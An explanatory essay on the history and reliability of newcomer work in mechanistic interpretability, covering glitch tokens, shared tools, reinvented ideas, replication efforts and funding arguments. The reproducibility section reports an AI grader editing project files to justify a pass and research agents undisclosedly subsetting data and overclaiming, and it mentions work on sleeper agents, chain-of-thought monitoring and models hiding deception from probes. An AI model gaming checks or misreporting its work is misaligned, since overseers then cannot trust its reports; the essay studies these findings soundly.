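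Readers of their post helped to find the cause. Before OpenAI trained GPT-2, a program built its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pair, so a string that occurred often enough became one token. The program's text included a great deal of Reddit, and some of the resulting tokens were the usernames of people who posted constantly in a forum devoted to counting upwards. OpenAI apparently left most of that text out when it trained the models themselves. The usernames still had tokens, but these almost never appeared in training, so the models learned very little about them and their embeddings stayed close to their random starting values.

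OpenAI soon changed ChatGPT so that the best-known glitch tokens no longer caused strange behavior, but the same cause affected other models. In 2024, *Fishing for Magikarp*, by Sander Land and Max Bartolo at the AI company Cohere, reported a systematic search that found undertrained tokens in a wide range of models. Land and Bartolo looked for tokens whose weights resembled those of tokens known to be unused, then confirmed the candidates by prompting the models. The same year, Yuxi Li and colleagues searched the vocabularies of seven models, starting from the observation that glitch tokens cluster together, much as Rumbelow and Watkins had noticed.

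The searches also showed that lying near the centre of the embedding space, the original clue, is an imperfect sign of a glitch token, and that the best indicator depends on how a model is built. The strange answers came from an ordinary mismatch between two sets of data, though they prompted much speculation about what the models were hiding. Engineers would have run into the problem eventually, since users kept meeting odd tokens, but perhaps only as scattered bug reports. The post gave the fault a memorable name and explained its cause, and developers can now check for it. The finding is useful for testing and security but has little bearing on whether a model has dangerous aims.

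### Software and teaching material

Tools are harder to trace than findings, because people use them without writing about it. TransformerLens is the clearest case. Nanda modelled it on a private tool he had used at Anthropic, so it gave outsiders something laboratory researchers already had. Turner and colleagues ran their steering experiments with it. Programmers can read activations without it, and academic groups later built alternatives such as Bau Lab's nnsight and Stanford's pyvene. Without Nanda, outside researchers would have had such a tool about a year later, and most of the projects covered here started during that year.

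SAELens, which Joseph Bloom started as an independent researcher, does the same job for sparse autoencoders. Joad and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute used it to load Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and the autoencoders Arditi had released for a Llama model. A team with no connection to the training programmes could therefore test a MATS finding with tools from two outsiders, which probably made it easier to show where the original claim fell short.

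The developer Johnny Lin founded Neuronpedia as a site for browsing features, and it now distributes other resources too. In September 2026, Makwana's *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* used a lens that Neuronpedia had published for a small Qwen model. The lens translates activations into the words the model is likely to say. Working alone on a laptop, Makwana reversed it to make steering vectors from a few chosen words, and compared them with a vector from another public collection. His vectors worked well for simple behaviours, such as writing in capitals, and badly for behaviours that a few words can't capture. Anthropic had introduced this kind of lens earlier that year, so by then ideas were also moving from laboratories to outsiders through tools that outsiders had built.

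ARENA has done something similar for training. Its course materials are free online, and Callum McDougall, who led the copy-suppression work, wrote much of them. Lan and colleagues credit ARENA with turning the field's experimental methods into a systematic curriculum, but note that teaching people to run experiments does not provide a way to check the results. Universities might eventually have produced comparable courses, but people were already arriving in 2022, and ARENA could draw on a bootcamp that Redwood Research had run before it stopped working on interpretability. Lan and colleagues also list steering among the field's practical applications, but warn that it can degrade on unfamiliar inputs, as Tan's team had found.

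## How much of the work repeated what was already known?

Newcomers learned both their methods and their idea of the field's past from courses and tutorials. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) pointed out in *Mechanistic?* that popular guides to mechanistic interpretability started their reading on language models with work from 2021 or 2022. Academics had been looking inside such models since about 2016, so critics suspected newcomers of repeating older research under new names. Critics also complained that many beginners were doing nearly the same project at the same time.

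### Two communities

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe had both published in the older tradition, which developed within natural language processing. Its researchers trained probes, studied single neurons and read attention patterns. They also debated whether the correlations they found showed what a model actually used. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and quickly became one of the most popular at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. In 2020 ACL gave interpretability its own track at its main conference.

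Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while working on image models. He wanted to distinguish his study of circuits from most interpretability research on images at the time, which used saliency maps to highlight the pixels that influenced an answer. His approach was new for images. But when he and his colleagues turned to language models in 2021, other researchers were already studying them with similar aims and methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the two groups differed mainly in culture. Members of the newer group often came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, and many worried that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

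The groups also published in different places. Until mid-2023 most mechanistic research appeared on forums such as LessWrong, on chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. ACL's policy on preprints, which are papers posted before review, discouraged others until it changed. Many academics didn't know the forum work existed.

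Once mechanistic researchers started publishing at conferences, academics noticed how little of the older literature they cited. Jacob Andreas, a language researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Yonatan Belinkov, one of BlackboxNLP's founders, praised a 2023 paper on controlling models through their representations but said it ignored about five years of work on the topic. Andy Zou and Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote that paper, were established researchers, not beginners. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), the usual reply from the mechanistic side was that detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight than the older methods.

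### Old ideas under new names

Casper had made the same complaint from inside the safety community in February 2023, in *EIS V*, another post in his sequence. He had often heard people advise junior researchers to start projects and not spend much time reading. He agreed that practice was essential but thought this advice produced blind spots. He listed several ideas he believed the community had reinvented or renamed.

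One of Casper's examples of repeated work was the search for hypotheses about what a network computes, which he compared to automatic program-writing. By 2023 academics already had methods that turned networks into decision trees or short programs, while circuit researchers were doing similar work by hand. Casper admitted that the academic methods had not scaled well either. A reader replied that mechanistic researchers might well learn from this neglected literature, but correctly noted that the resemblance did not show that anyone had reinvented it.

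Casper had a better case with superposition. Simon Thorpe wrote in 1989 about codes that represent more concepts than they have dimensions. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues described "entangled" representations in 2012, and a large literature on separating them followed. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues used "superposition" to describe how a word with several meanings is stored. Casper accepted that Olah's group knew the work on entanglement, but said its 2017 and 2020 papers hardly discussed it. Because most of the earlier research used other terms, a beginner who searched for "superposition" would have missed it.

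Entanglement and superposition are slightly different. Suppose a network has two neurons and two features, and each neuron responds to both features. The features are entangled, but rotating the axes can give each one its own neuron. If the two neurons store five features, the features are in superposition, and no rotation can give each one its own axis. Chan (2024) made a similar distinction in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* and noted that neuroscientists were discussing neurons with several meanings in the 1960s. The newer community asked a more precise question than the older term suggested, but the underlying idea was decades old.

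### Two methods compared with their older versions

Newcomers added little to activation patching. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, by Jesse Vig and colleagues and by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, although Nanda's guide to the field credited it to a 2022 paper on editing facts in a language model. Geiger's group, at Stanford, called the activation swaps "interchange interventions", and Redwood Research called them "resampling ablations" when it built causal scrubbing in 2022. Jenner and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions*, described the two as exactly the same idea.

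Causal scrubbing as a whole did something that Geiger's early method could not, as a simplified version of an example from Jenner and colleagues shows. In it, a network decides whether a number lies between 5 and 10. Its five identical parts each answer the whole question, and the network follows the majority. Someone wrongly claims that two parts check only whether the number is at least 5, two check only whether it is at most 10, and one checks both, and that the network answers yes when at least four parts do.

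Geiger's early test swapped one part's activation at a time. One changed vote can't overturn the other four, so the network's answer stays the same. The wrong explanation also predicts this, so it gets a perfect score.

Causal scrubbing swaps the inputs to all the parts at once. Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, and the network's input is 7. According to the explanation, the first two parts respond only to whether the number is at least 5, so the test may give them 18 instead. The next two may get 1. Each of these four parts now outputs yes only half the time, while the fifth always does. To answer yes, the network needs at least two more yes outputs from the four, which it gets in 11 of 16 cases. If the explanation were correct, the answer would be yes every time, so the test shows that the explanation is wrong.

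Geiger's group was also allowing several swaps at once by January 2023. The methods still differed when a part sends its output along two routes. Causal scrubbing can give the part a different input on each route, which tests finer claims about which connections matter, but its computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. Causal scrubbing is also more lenient in one way, because an explanation claiming that everything in the network matters permits no swaps and always passes. Jenner and colleagues found that each method accepted some explanations that another rejected, although they expected the methods to give similar results in practice.

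Work on sparse autoencoders also repeated much of an earlier method. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021) had already proposed that a transformer's activations are a "sparse linear superposition" of basic elements. It described learning a list of these elements from the activations and interpreting each one by the texts that activated it most. This was most of the method that outsiders tried the following year. Their main change was to replace sparse coding, which has to search for the best combination of elements for each activation, with a trained encoder that finds one in a single step. This modest change made the method practical at scale.

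The earlier work still causes resentment. *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical song on the website of the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, who works with Geiger, includes the claim that SPINE "set the rules way back, but now it's cool". SPINE is an even older method for making word representations sparse.

Saphra and Wiegreffe fully credit the newer community with one finding on language models, Anthropic's work on induction heads. Academics had already described individual attention heads, but Anthropic explained how pairs of heads work together, which excited the older community too.

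### Did beginners all do the same project?

Nobody seems to have counted how many newcomer projects duplicated one another. The closest available evidence is a record of who worked on Nanda's list of open problems. Jay Bailey, a reader of the list, put the problems in a public spreadsheet where people could add their own finished or planned projects. He explained in *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* that he wanted to help people browse the problems and avoid duplicating work.

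Among the first 98 problems in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, 28 have at least one entry and 11 have more than one. Entries were voluntary, so the true numbers are surely higher. Still, the sheet gives little sign that many people worked on every problem, and its entries are concentrated on the easiest ones. Six of the seven algorithmic tasks marked for beginners have an entry, compared with one of the 23 problems about very small language models.

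Entries on the same problem sometimes build on earlier work instead of repeating it. On how models continue sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", the sheet links to a forum post, a paper that took the post further, and a hackathon project. Arithmetic looks more repetitive. The sheet links to an October 2023 explanation of how a small transformer adds, and to two posts on two-digit subtraction. Someone was working on five-digit addition and subtraction in November 2023, and someone else signed up for five-digit addition in April 2025. At least three entries are about finding the largest number in a list or pair.

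Projects can also be repetitive when their tasks differ. *TinySQL* (2025), a dataset of database queries built for interpretability research, was partly a response to this problem. The paper criticised early circuit studies for covering very specialised tasks with "few natural paths for extension", and for leaving the next step unclear once somebody understood a model's behaviour in one setting. Many such studies could each be new and still contribute less together than one project that others could extend.

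Experienced researchers also clustered around the same topics. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 works that followed Anthropic's 2023 paper on sparse autoencoders within about a year, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote several of them.

### What repetition is good for

Nanda expected many beginners' projects to fail. In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* he told readers that a project that flopped but taught them something was "still a big win", and that PhD students usually take years to learn research skills. This answers the complaint about repetition when the work is practice. Nobody objects when chemistry students repeat old experiments, and a student who re-solves a known problem can check the answer. The defence is weaker when the author presents the project as a discovery or a funder counts it as one.

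Independent rediscovery can also be evidence that an idea is sound. Jenner and colleagues thought that recent approaches to testing explanations had arrived at similar answers mostly independently, which suggests that the idea is a natural one and not just one group's habit. Beginners who used the same tutorial, the same software library and GPT-2 small were much less independent, so if they agreed, they might all have made the same mistake.

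Another defence is that a new framing can make an old idea usable. Potential energy began as a mathematical shortcut for calculating gravitational forces and added no new physics, but modern physics is hard to imagine without it. Some of Casper's readers made similar arguments, and one downvoted his post for treating reinvention as a fault. Sparse autoencoders partly support this defence. Older sparse methods had been available for years, but the approach spread through the field only after people connected it to superposition and ran it at scale.

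Casper accepted that new framings can be productive but saw no such benefit in this case. He said the difference in vocabulary had confused and limited him. He also thought the literature on entanglement had produced several valuable ways of building more readable networks, while the safety community had produced none. Another reader replied that groups often use different words for the same subject, and asked for a specific known result that somebody had claimed as new. Casper answered that he objected less to missing citations than to a line of research that had caused confusion and redundant work for no good reason. Activation patching is a better example of what the reader asked for than anything Casper offered, but it is mostly a case of misplaced credit, and little work seems to have been wasted on it.

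Forums let people publish small, unfinished or negative results, which journal reviewers often reject, and academics now cite these posts. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that explainability research should put foundations before ad-hoc methods, cites the forum post in which Google DeepMind's team reported negative results on sparse autoencoders. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites one of Casper's posts.

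Readers on a forum can also do some of a reviewer's work. One reader of Casper's post suggested that causal scrubbing overlapped with the Stanford research, and within months Jenner and colleagues published their detailed comparison. But this came after publication and depended on somebody knowing the other literature. A reviewer from BlackboxNLP would probably have raised the overlap at once. Peer review misses things too, since the two incompatible explanations of networks that combine permutations both passed it.

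### Known problems, met again

The isolation did the most harm where the older community had already learned how its methods fail. Probing researchers found in 2018 and 2019 that a probe can seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. By 2021 they were also testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds. Saphra and Wiegreffe warned in 2024 that much of the criticism of older probes also applied to sparse autoencoders and newer linear probes.

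The checks on autoencoders came late. The best-known comparison with random networks appeared in 2025, seven years after the similar finding on probes. The tests in which ordinary linear probes beat autoencoders also appeared in 2025. One commenter later called the method's disappointing results unsurprising and asked why the community had taken so long to notice. That criticism is partly hindsight, but the older literature did show which comparisons to run first.

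The two communities have since moved closer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together people, including Casper, from the large laboratories, universities, nonprofits and MATS. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the field back to work on neural networks in the 1980s and finds that scattered groups have increasingly adopted the mechanistic label. The vocabularies are merging too. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well sparse autoencoders and probes separate concepts such as sentiment and tense, a question that researchers on entanglement had been asking since 2012.

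## Can the published work be reproduced?

Many of the corrections described so far began when somebody reran a published experiment, but researchers have done this mostly for famous results. Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of interpretability papers, by newcomers or anyone else, and counted how many give the same numbers when rerun. The closest attempt covered 30 research projects, and people had carried out only ten of them.

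### Thirty projects and a checklist

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) introduced MechEvalAgent, an AI system that judges a research project by running its code as well as reading its report. They tried it on mechanistic interpretability because claims in this field usually name a specific mechanism, which others can test by repeating the experiment.

The projects fell into three groups of ten. In the first, an AI agent tried to replicate known results, including the Mary-and-John circuit, the copy-suppression head, modular addition and a hackathon project on how GPT-2 small chooses pronouns. In the second, an agent investigated open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The third group was code that human researchers had released with their papers.

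MechEvalAgent graded every project against a list of yes-or-no checks in three areas:

- **Coherence** covers whether the conclusions match the results, whether the code follows the plan, and whether the main results come with error bars or statistical tests.
- **Reproducibility** covers whether the code runs and calculates what it should, and whether a fresh session of the AI, without access to the report, gets the same numbers to within 5%.
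- **Generalisability** covers whether the finding holds for at least one example in another model or on new data.

The system graded each project three times, and a check counted as passed only if it passed all three times. Three team members also graded the projects by hand, one person per project.

More than 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The human graders found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. Versions of MechEvalAgent that could not run the code agreed with the human graders about 45% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the full system.

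The 90% figure sounds worse than it is, because a project counted towards it by failing any one of up to 11 reproducibility checks. If a project had a 79% chance of passing each check, about the average for the human-written code, and the checks were independent, it would have about a 93% chance of failing at least one of 11 (1 − 0.79¹¹). Some checks also had more to do with tidy code than with correct results. One looked for repeated blocks of code, and human graders agreed with MechEvalAgent on it only 30–40% of the time.

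Many of the other failures came from missing software packages, models that would not load and arrays of the wrong shape. These errors make a finding hard to check, but they are not evidence for or against it. A few problems were more serious. One repository, for a paper on erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for the probes and simulated attacks whose results the paper reported. In another project, an agent scored its circuit at 0.66 using only the first 20 examples, which it did not disclose, and the rerun gave 0.72.

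The agents also overclaimed. One reported strong support for its version of the Mary-and-John circuit, although the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's preference for the right name, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong one. This is not evidence against the original paper, because the checklist graded only the agent's attempt.

The human-written repositories passed 78.9% of the checks, slightly more than the agents' replications (75.0%) and open-ended projects (75.7%). Six of the ten human-written repositories gave error bars or statistical tests for their main results, while none of the 20 agent projects did. All the failures to generalise were in the human-written group, but Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstration code that the researchers had written for one type of model.

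Ten repositories are too few to say much about the field. MechEvalAgent also tended to avoid giving bad marks when a check was ambiguous, and in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass. *Mechanist* (2026) used 16 recent interpretability papers, but to compare AI research systems. Each system received only a paper's claim and had to design its own experiment, so the scores measure the systems rather than the papers.

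### Why few people rerun experiments

In a 2025 forum discussion about the lack of replications in AI safety, one of the three researchers who had re-tested the Mary-and-John circuit said that running released code is usually easy and gives the same numbers. Rewriting the experiment from scratch is much more likely to expose bugs and poor design choices, the researcher said, but it takes a long time and earns little credit. The researcher had done it mainly because it also helped with building a software library.

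Late that year, Zephaniah Roe, a student at the University of Chicago, wrote in *zroe1's shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, about having trouble replicating several well-received safety papers. Roe thought one popular paper was mostly false and owed its good statistics to a very specific evaluation setup, but didn't name it, saying that would be unfair without a full rerun. One reader replied that without examples the complaint was indistinguishable from noise. Roe estimated that a junior researcher could check how solid a paper was in 10–25 hours, and that about $200,000 a year would pay a small team to check most of the important ones.

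Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research agreed that many safety papers don't replicate well, but said many replicate in part, and whether that matters depends on what the paper claimed. Neel Nanda worried about papers that are basically right but depend on details nobody wrote down, which a replicator could easily mistake for false papers. Roe accepted this, but thought a fragile result quickly becomes misleading if the paper claims too much. That seems right, because readers will think an effect is more general than it is if the paper leaves out the settings it requires.

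Money was probably not the main obstacle, since Nanda and several other readers offered to help pay for a good replication effort. Beginners can also get small grants from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. It has given 77 quick grants worth a little over $50,000 in total, most of them for computing costs, and it funds replications among other projects. Career incentives are harder to fix. Lan and colleagues point out that researchers face deadlines and need new papers, and that checking a small part of someone else's paper brings little prestige. A replication that confirms a known result may not seem to count as a result for a newcomer trying to get hired.

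*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, the plan for a dedicated replication team, argues that bounties and online comments would not be enough. Even a minimal replication of an ambitious paper can cost thousands of dollars in computing. Comments work only if outsiders study the paper closely and its authors are willing to revise it, which is a lot to ask of an author with 50 papers. The plan also warns that people paid to find bad papers will come back with convincing stories, as would people paid to find haunted houses. It predicts that most replications will find that everything works, with at most a couple of very minor issues.

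One commenter asked for an example from the past five years of a fairly important paper that went unquestioned for so long that an early replication would have saved effort. Someone replied with an older Redwood paper on adversarial training, whose authors had themselves admitted that parts of the first write-up were misleading. Sparse autoencoders would have been a better example, because researchers had built on them for more than a year before comparisons with random networks and simple probes appeared. But those comparisons were new tests, and rerunning the original experiments would not have revealed the problem.

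Another commenter suspected that laboratories already replicate important work privately, since they have to test a technique before they adopt it. Someone replied that they doubted this, and that private checks don't help anyone outside the laboratory.

### What Second Look Research has rerun

The plan led to Second Look Research, which ran a summer fellowship in 2026 for people replicating AI safety papers. The fellows found that some code was incomplete, some used different settings from the paper, and some had never been released. Writing up a result could take longer than the engineering.

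Much of this work concerns models' behaviour or written reasoning, not their internals. For example, Dhoot's *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* confirmed on 11 models that, when the task is easy, a model's written reasoning mostly hides what influenced its answer. At least two of the replications are relevant to interpretability.

*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* repeats an experiment by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. In the experiment, a model copies out a sentence after being told to think, or not to think, about an unrelated word such as "mirrors". The researcher measures how strongly the model's activations point in the direction for that word. Lindsey found a stronger signal in Claude models when they were told to think about the word. The replication reports the same effect in all 14 open models tested, which had between 0.3 billion and 235 billion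 parameters.

The fellows suspected that "internal state control" occurs simply because the instruction marks the sentence as worth attending to, not because the models monitor their own thoughts. Their reason was that even the smallest models showed the effect, and it did not clearly grow with size. They also told two Qwen models to hide their deception from a probe, and neither could.

Other people have independently reached similar results. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B* found the same effect, though smaller, in one of Google's open models. A related Anthropic experiment adds a steering vector to a model and tests whether the model notices. In *Introspection or confusion?*, a self-described newcomer to interpretability easily reproduced the effect in small models but concluded that it came from noise caused by the steering. Nanda replicated some other Anthropic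 findings on an open model for a set of commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, which Anthropic published. The measurements in both experiments on internal states reproduced well, but people disagreed about what they meant.

The second interpretability replication tested a claim by Stevinson and colleagues that superposition makes networks easier to fool with small, deliberate changes to the input, because features that share space interfere with one another. The fellows reproduced all three main claims in toy networks, but some of the numbers were quite different. For a network with ten features in five dimensions, the paper reported that 87.2% of answers stayed correct under attack, while the released code gave 97.0% and the fellows' own version gave 70.5%. One reason is that the released code left out the stronger attack described in the paper, which uses several random starting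 points, so running the code alone would not test the paper's method.

Second Look has planned an autumn pilot in which one part-time undergraduate reruns its existing replications on new models, at a cost of up to about $5,000 each. This would show whether findings last as models change, which few people check. The team picks papers partly for their influence and partly because they seem unlikely to hold up, so the pilot won't show how reliable the field is, and a typical hackathon project wouldn't qualify.

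### Reviewing papers after publication

Lan and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Martian, propose a public platform to make checking results a permanent part of the field. Researchers could post replications, failed experiments and partial results that don't fit in a paper, and anyone could comment at any time. Much of this discussion already happens on forums, social media and chat servers, where it is scattered and easily lost. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews and replications, as programmers do with code, which might give newcomers a career incentive to do this work.

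They would also turn recurring lessons into guidelines that people can keep revising. Early examples include running a method on a random network, testing on data nobody hand-picked, and reporting failures. A third part of the proposal would record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If one turned out to be false, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. Such alerts could have reminded later researchers that the Mary-and-John circuit was incomplete.

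People may treat a completed checklist as proof of quality. Lan and colleagues warn about this "false sense of rigor" themselves and want their guidelines to be minimal and only one consideration among many. One guideline is to test explanations by intervening on the network. In the dispute over networks that combine permutations, both original teams had done this, and both explanations still needed replacing. A checklist would have caught a missing test, but not a test too weak to separate the two explanations.

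Bai and colleagues similarly say that MechEvalAgent can reveal specific weaknesses but can't guarantee that a project is good. Lan and colleagues also address the objection that standards could stifle a young field, by including only requirements that researchers can justify with evidence. Their proposal is still untested, since the platform had no users when they wrote it. Its success depends on people volunteering for work they now have little reason to do.

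### Is community work less reproducible?

Lan and colleagues write that leading experts' studies benefit from rigorous internal checks that the wider community lacks. They cite two papers as examples but give no figures for either group. Leading experts are also not always laboratory staff. Nanda, for example, was an independent researcher when he did his modular addition work, which is among the most thoroughly checked results in the field.

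The MechEvalAgent study can't show whether newcomers' work is reproducible. Seven of its ten human-written repositories come from papers co-written by David Bau, an academic who leads Bau Lab, and the sample was not meant to compare newcomers with other researchers. The study uses the hackathon project on pronouns only as a target for the agents. The 2025 complaints were about AI safety papers in general, and Second Look has mostly rerun influential papers, several of them from laboratories.

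Newcomers' work could be either harder or easier to reproduce than laboratories' work. A weekend project may have an untidy notebook and no error bars, and may have gone online without review. But newcomers mostly worked on small public models, so others can often repeat their experiments on a cheap computer. Laboratories can check their results internally, but outsiders can't rerun an experiment on a model they have no access to. Shlegeris gave the example of *Sleeper Agents*, a paper he contributed to, which found that hidden bad behaviour can survive safety training. Many follow-up experiments did not find the same thing, and he didn't fully understand why, partly because the original models were closed.

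The claim that community work is less rigorous therefore lacks a comparison group. Testing it would mean drawing papers and posts at random from both groups, matching them by year and type of experiment, and having people rerun them without knowing who wrote them. If 80% of one group's results reproduced and 60% of the other's, a study would need about 80 papers or posts from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. At Roe's 10–25 hours each, that is 1,600–4,000 hours, or roughly one to two years of work for one person. The total would probably be higher, because another team that tried to build on a single safety paper reported spending far longer than 25 hours on it.

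## Do a few large successes justify many weak projects?

Defenders can accept that most newcomers' projects were redundant, fragile or soon forgotten, and still think the effort was worthwhile. They argue that research projects vary greatly in value and that nobody can tell in advance which will matter, so it makes sense to fund many cheap projects and expect a few successes to justify the rest.

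### Where the argument comes from

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known version of this argument, which he called "hits-based giving", in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker he helped to run. A grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, so a donor who wants to do the most good has no reason to prefer the safe one. Karnofsky suspected that a small number of enormous successes produced much of philanthropy's impact. One of his examples was Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the only funder of the crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A donor who had paid for that research and a long list of failures would still have done a lot of good.

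It is hard to choose the successful projects in advance because, as Richard Ngo argued in a 2023 reply to Segerie under *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, nobody can list a breakthrough's uses beforehand. He added Galileo's astronomy to the example of electricity. He thought AI safety researchers spent too much time reasoning backwards from the result they wanted, and too little looking for lines of research that gave them useful feedback. But he also thought junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight, so his argument supports exploring the field but not the number of people who went into it.

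Segerie's later review of his own post illustrates how hard prediction is. He wrote that the success of sparse autoencoders had surprised him because friends had tried the general idea and it hadn't seemed to work.

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a discussion with Redwood researchers, Nanda asked whether speculative projects need a careful theory of how they will help, or whether a promising lead and "some feedback from reality" are enough. The Redwood researchers did not require a detailed theory, but they wanted either a clear argument that the work would eventually be useful or some way to check it against evidence, the simplest being improvement on a useful task over time. One added that very speculative bets can deserve some resources even when they rest on little more than intuition. The Redwood researchers were also willing to support interpretability while it performed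 worse than other methods, provided someone eventually made the comparison.

### Two hundred projects

Suppose newcomers complete 200 projects, each with a 1% chance of being a hit, meaning that it starts a major line of research or introduces a widely used method. The expected number of hits is 200 × 0.01 = 2, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If each project's chance is only 0.2%, the expected number falls to 0.4 and the chance of at least one hit falls to about 33%.

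Whether the effort is worthwhile also depends on what a hit is worth and what the projects cost:

net value = N × (p × c × V − k)

A few large successes justify many weak projects only if the expected value of each project exceeds its cost. The expected value is the chance of a hit, times the value of a hit, times the share of that value that would not have come about anyway. The cost includes any harm the project does and the value of whatever else the researcher would have done. If none of a hit's value would have come about anyway, a hit must be worth more than 100 times the cost of a project when the chance of a hit is 1%, and more than 500 times when it is 0.2%. If the cost exceeds the expected value, adding projects increases the expected loss.

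Some attempts were cheap. A hackathon entry takes a weekend, and BlueDot's quick grants have averaged about $650. A training programme costs much more. MATS paid its scholars $4,800 a month in the summer of 2023, or about $11,000 each for ten weeks. That excludes housing, offices and the time of experienced mentors, which MATS considered its main constraint.

Projects also don't realistically all have the same chance of success. The best-known successes came mostly from people who had experienced mentors or had already worked as researchers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 of the 200 projects have good mentors and a 4% chance each, while the other 160 have a 0.25% chance each. The expected number of hits is still 1.6 + 0.4 = 2, but cancelling the 160 weaker projects would lose only a fifth of the expected hits. A good average return doesn't justify the weakest projects, which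 have to be worth the resources they use.

According to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, MATS similarly expected most of its impact to come from its most promising scholars, so it accepted 69 of 461 applicants that summer. It chose to risk rejecting a strong applicant rather than admit a weak one. This is nearly the opposite of backing everyone in the hope of an unexpected success.

Still, nobody selects very accurately. An internal analysis by MATS (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who was admitted but had almost no relation to those ratings. These figures cover only people who were admitted, which makes applications look less informative than they are, and mentors' ratings don't measure whether a project became a large success.

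*Talent vs Luck* (2018), a paper on the role of chance in success, cites studies in which holders of large research grants had less impact per dollar and concentrating funds brought diminishing returns. Those studies covered established scientists, so they are better evidence for spreading money among competent people than for giving it to beginners without screening.

### Would laboratories have found the same things?

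Karnofsky warned that a donor who funds a project that suits another funder may only be funding it a little sooner than the other would have, or may be backing something the other had good reasons to decline. In interpretability, laboratories were in a similar position to that other funder, since they had more money, larger models and many of the same ideas as independent researchers.

A rough estimate of c is the time an outsider saved divided by the time the finding stays useful. Lee Sharkey guessed that his team's early work on sparse autoencoders saved Anthropic at most four months. If the method is useful for five years and its value accrues evenly, c is 4/60, or about 7%. If both hits in the example were like this, together they would be worth about 0.13 of a hit that nobody else would have made. For the 200 projects to break even, each hit would have to be worth 1,500 times the cost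 of a project instead of 100 times. TransformerLens probably arrived about a year early, which would make c 20% and the threshold 500 times.

The discount depends heavily on how long people have before powerful AI arrives. If safety research can make a difference only for the next two years, four months is a sixth of that time, compared with a fifteenth of five years. The calculation also assumes that a laboratory would have shared its result. Anthropic had kept its equivalent of TransformerLens private, so most of TransformerLens's value came from being public. Re-testing other people's claims may need the smallest discount, because so few people had an incentive to do it.

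In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, a survey of people from the first four MATS programmes, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 14% said the programme had sped publication up by one to six months, while 10% said it had done so by more than six months. These answers concern only the respondents' own publications. Even if a respondent would not have written a paper without MATS, somebody else might still have published the same finding that year.

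### Herding, false hits and harm

The 87% figure assumes that the 200 projects succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they form ten groups of 20, and that the projects in each group pursue the same idea and succeed or fail together. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or less than 10%. Real projects are less closely linked than this, but newcomers shared tutorials, software and small models, and many studies of sparse autoencoders relied on the same assumption about what the method finds.

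Herding also goes against the advice that comes with hits-based giving. Karnofsky's ideal grant supports somebody with an unusual approach that few others appreciate, and he was wary of ideas that already had wide support. The grant-maker, now called Coefficient Giving, says in its current statement of the approach, *Hits-Based Giving*, that it still tries to avoid overcrowded areas and won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. By 2023 interpretability was one of the most popular choices for people entering AI safety, so a project similar to many others was a poor example of a neglected bet.

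MATS tried to support a range of research, and its 15 mentors in the summer of 2023 covered a dozen agendas, including some very speculative ones. One reader of the retrospective worried that too many scholars chose projects with clear feedback and visible results, at the expense of neglected ideas. A staff member replied that projects which "touch reality" often had the highest expected value, and that MATS supported speculative work partly to hedge. The staff member also acknowledged that funders' preferences influenced the choice of mentors. The Redwood researchers wanted feedback from reality in a speculative project too, but such feedback also draws people towards the same tractable problems.

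A successful paper is useful only if people notice it. *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails* (2026) puts "sleeping beauties", papers that are noticed only after a long delay, at about 0.01% of all papers, so most papers that become influential attract attention early. This is only partly reassuring, because citations can't reveal good work that nobody ever noticed.

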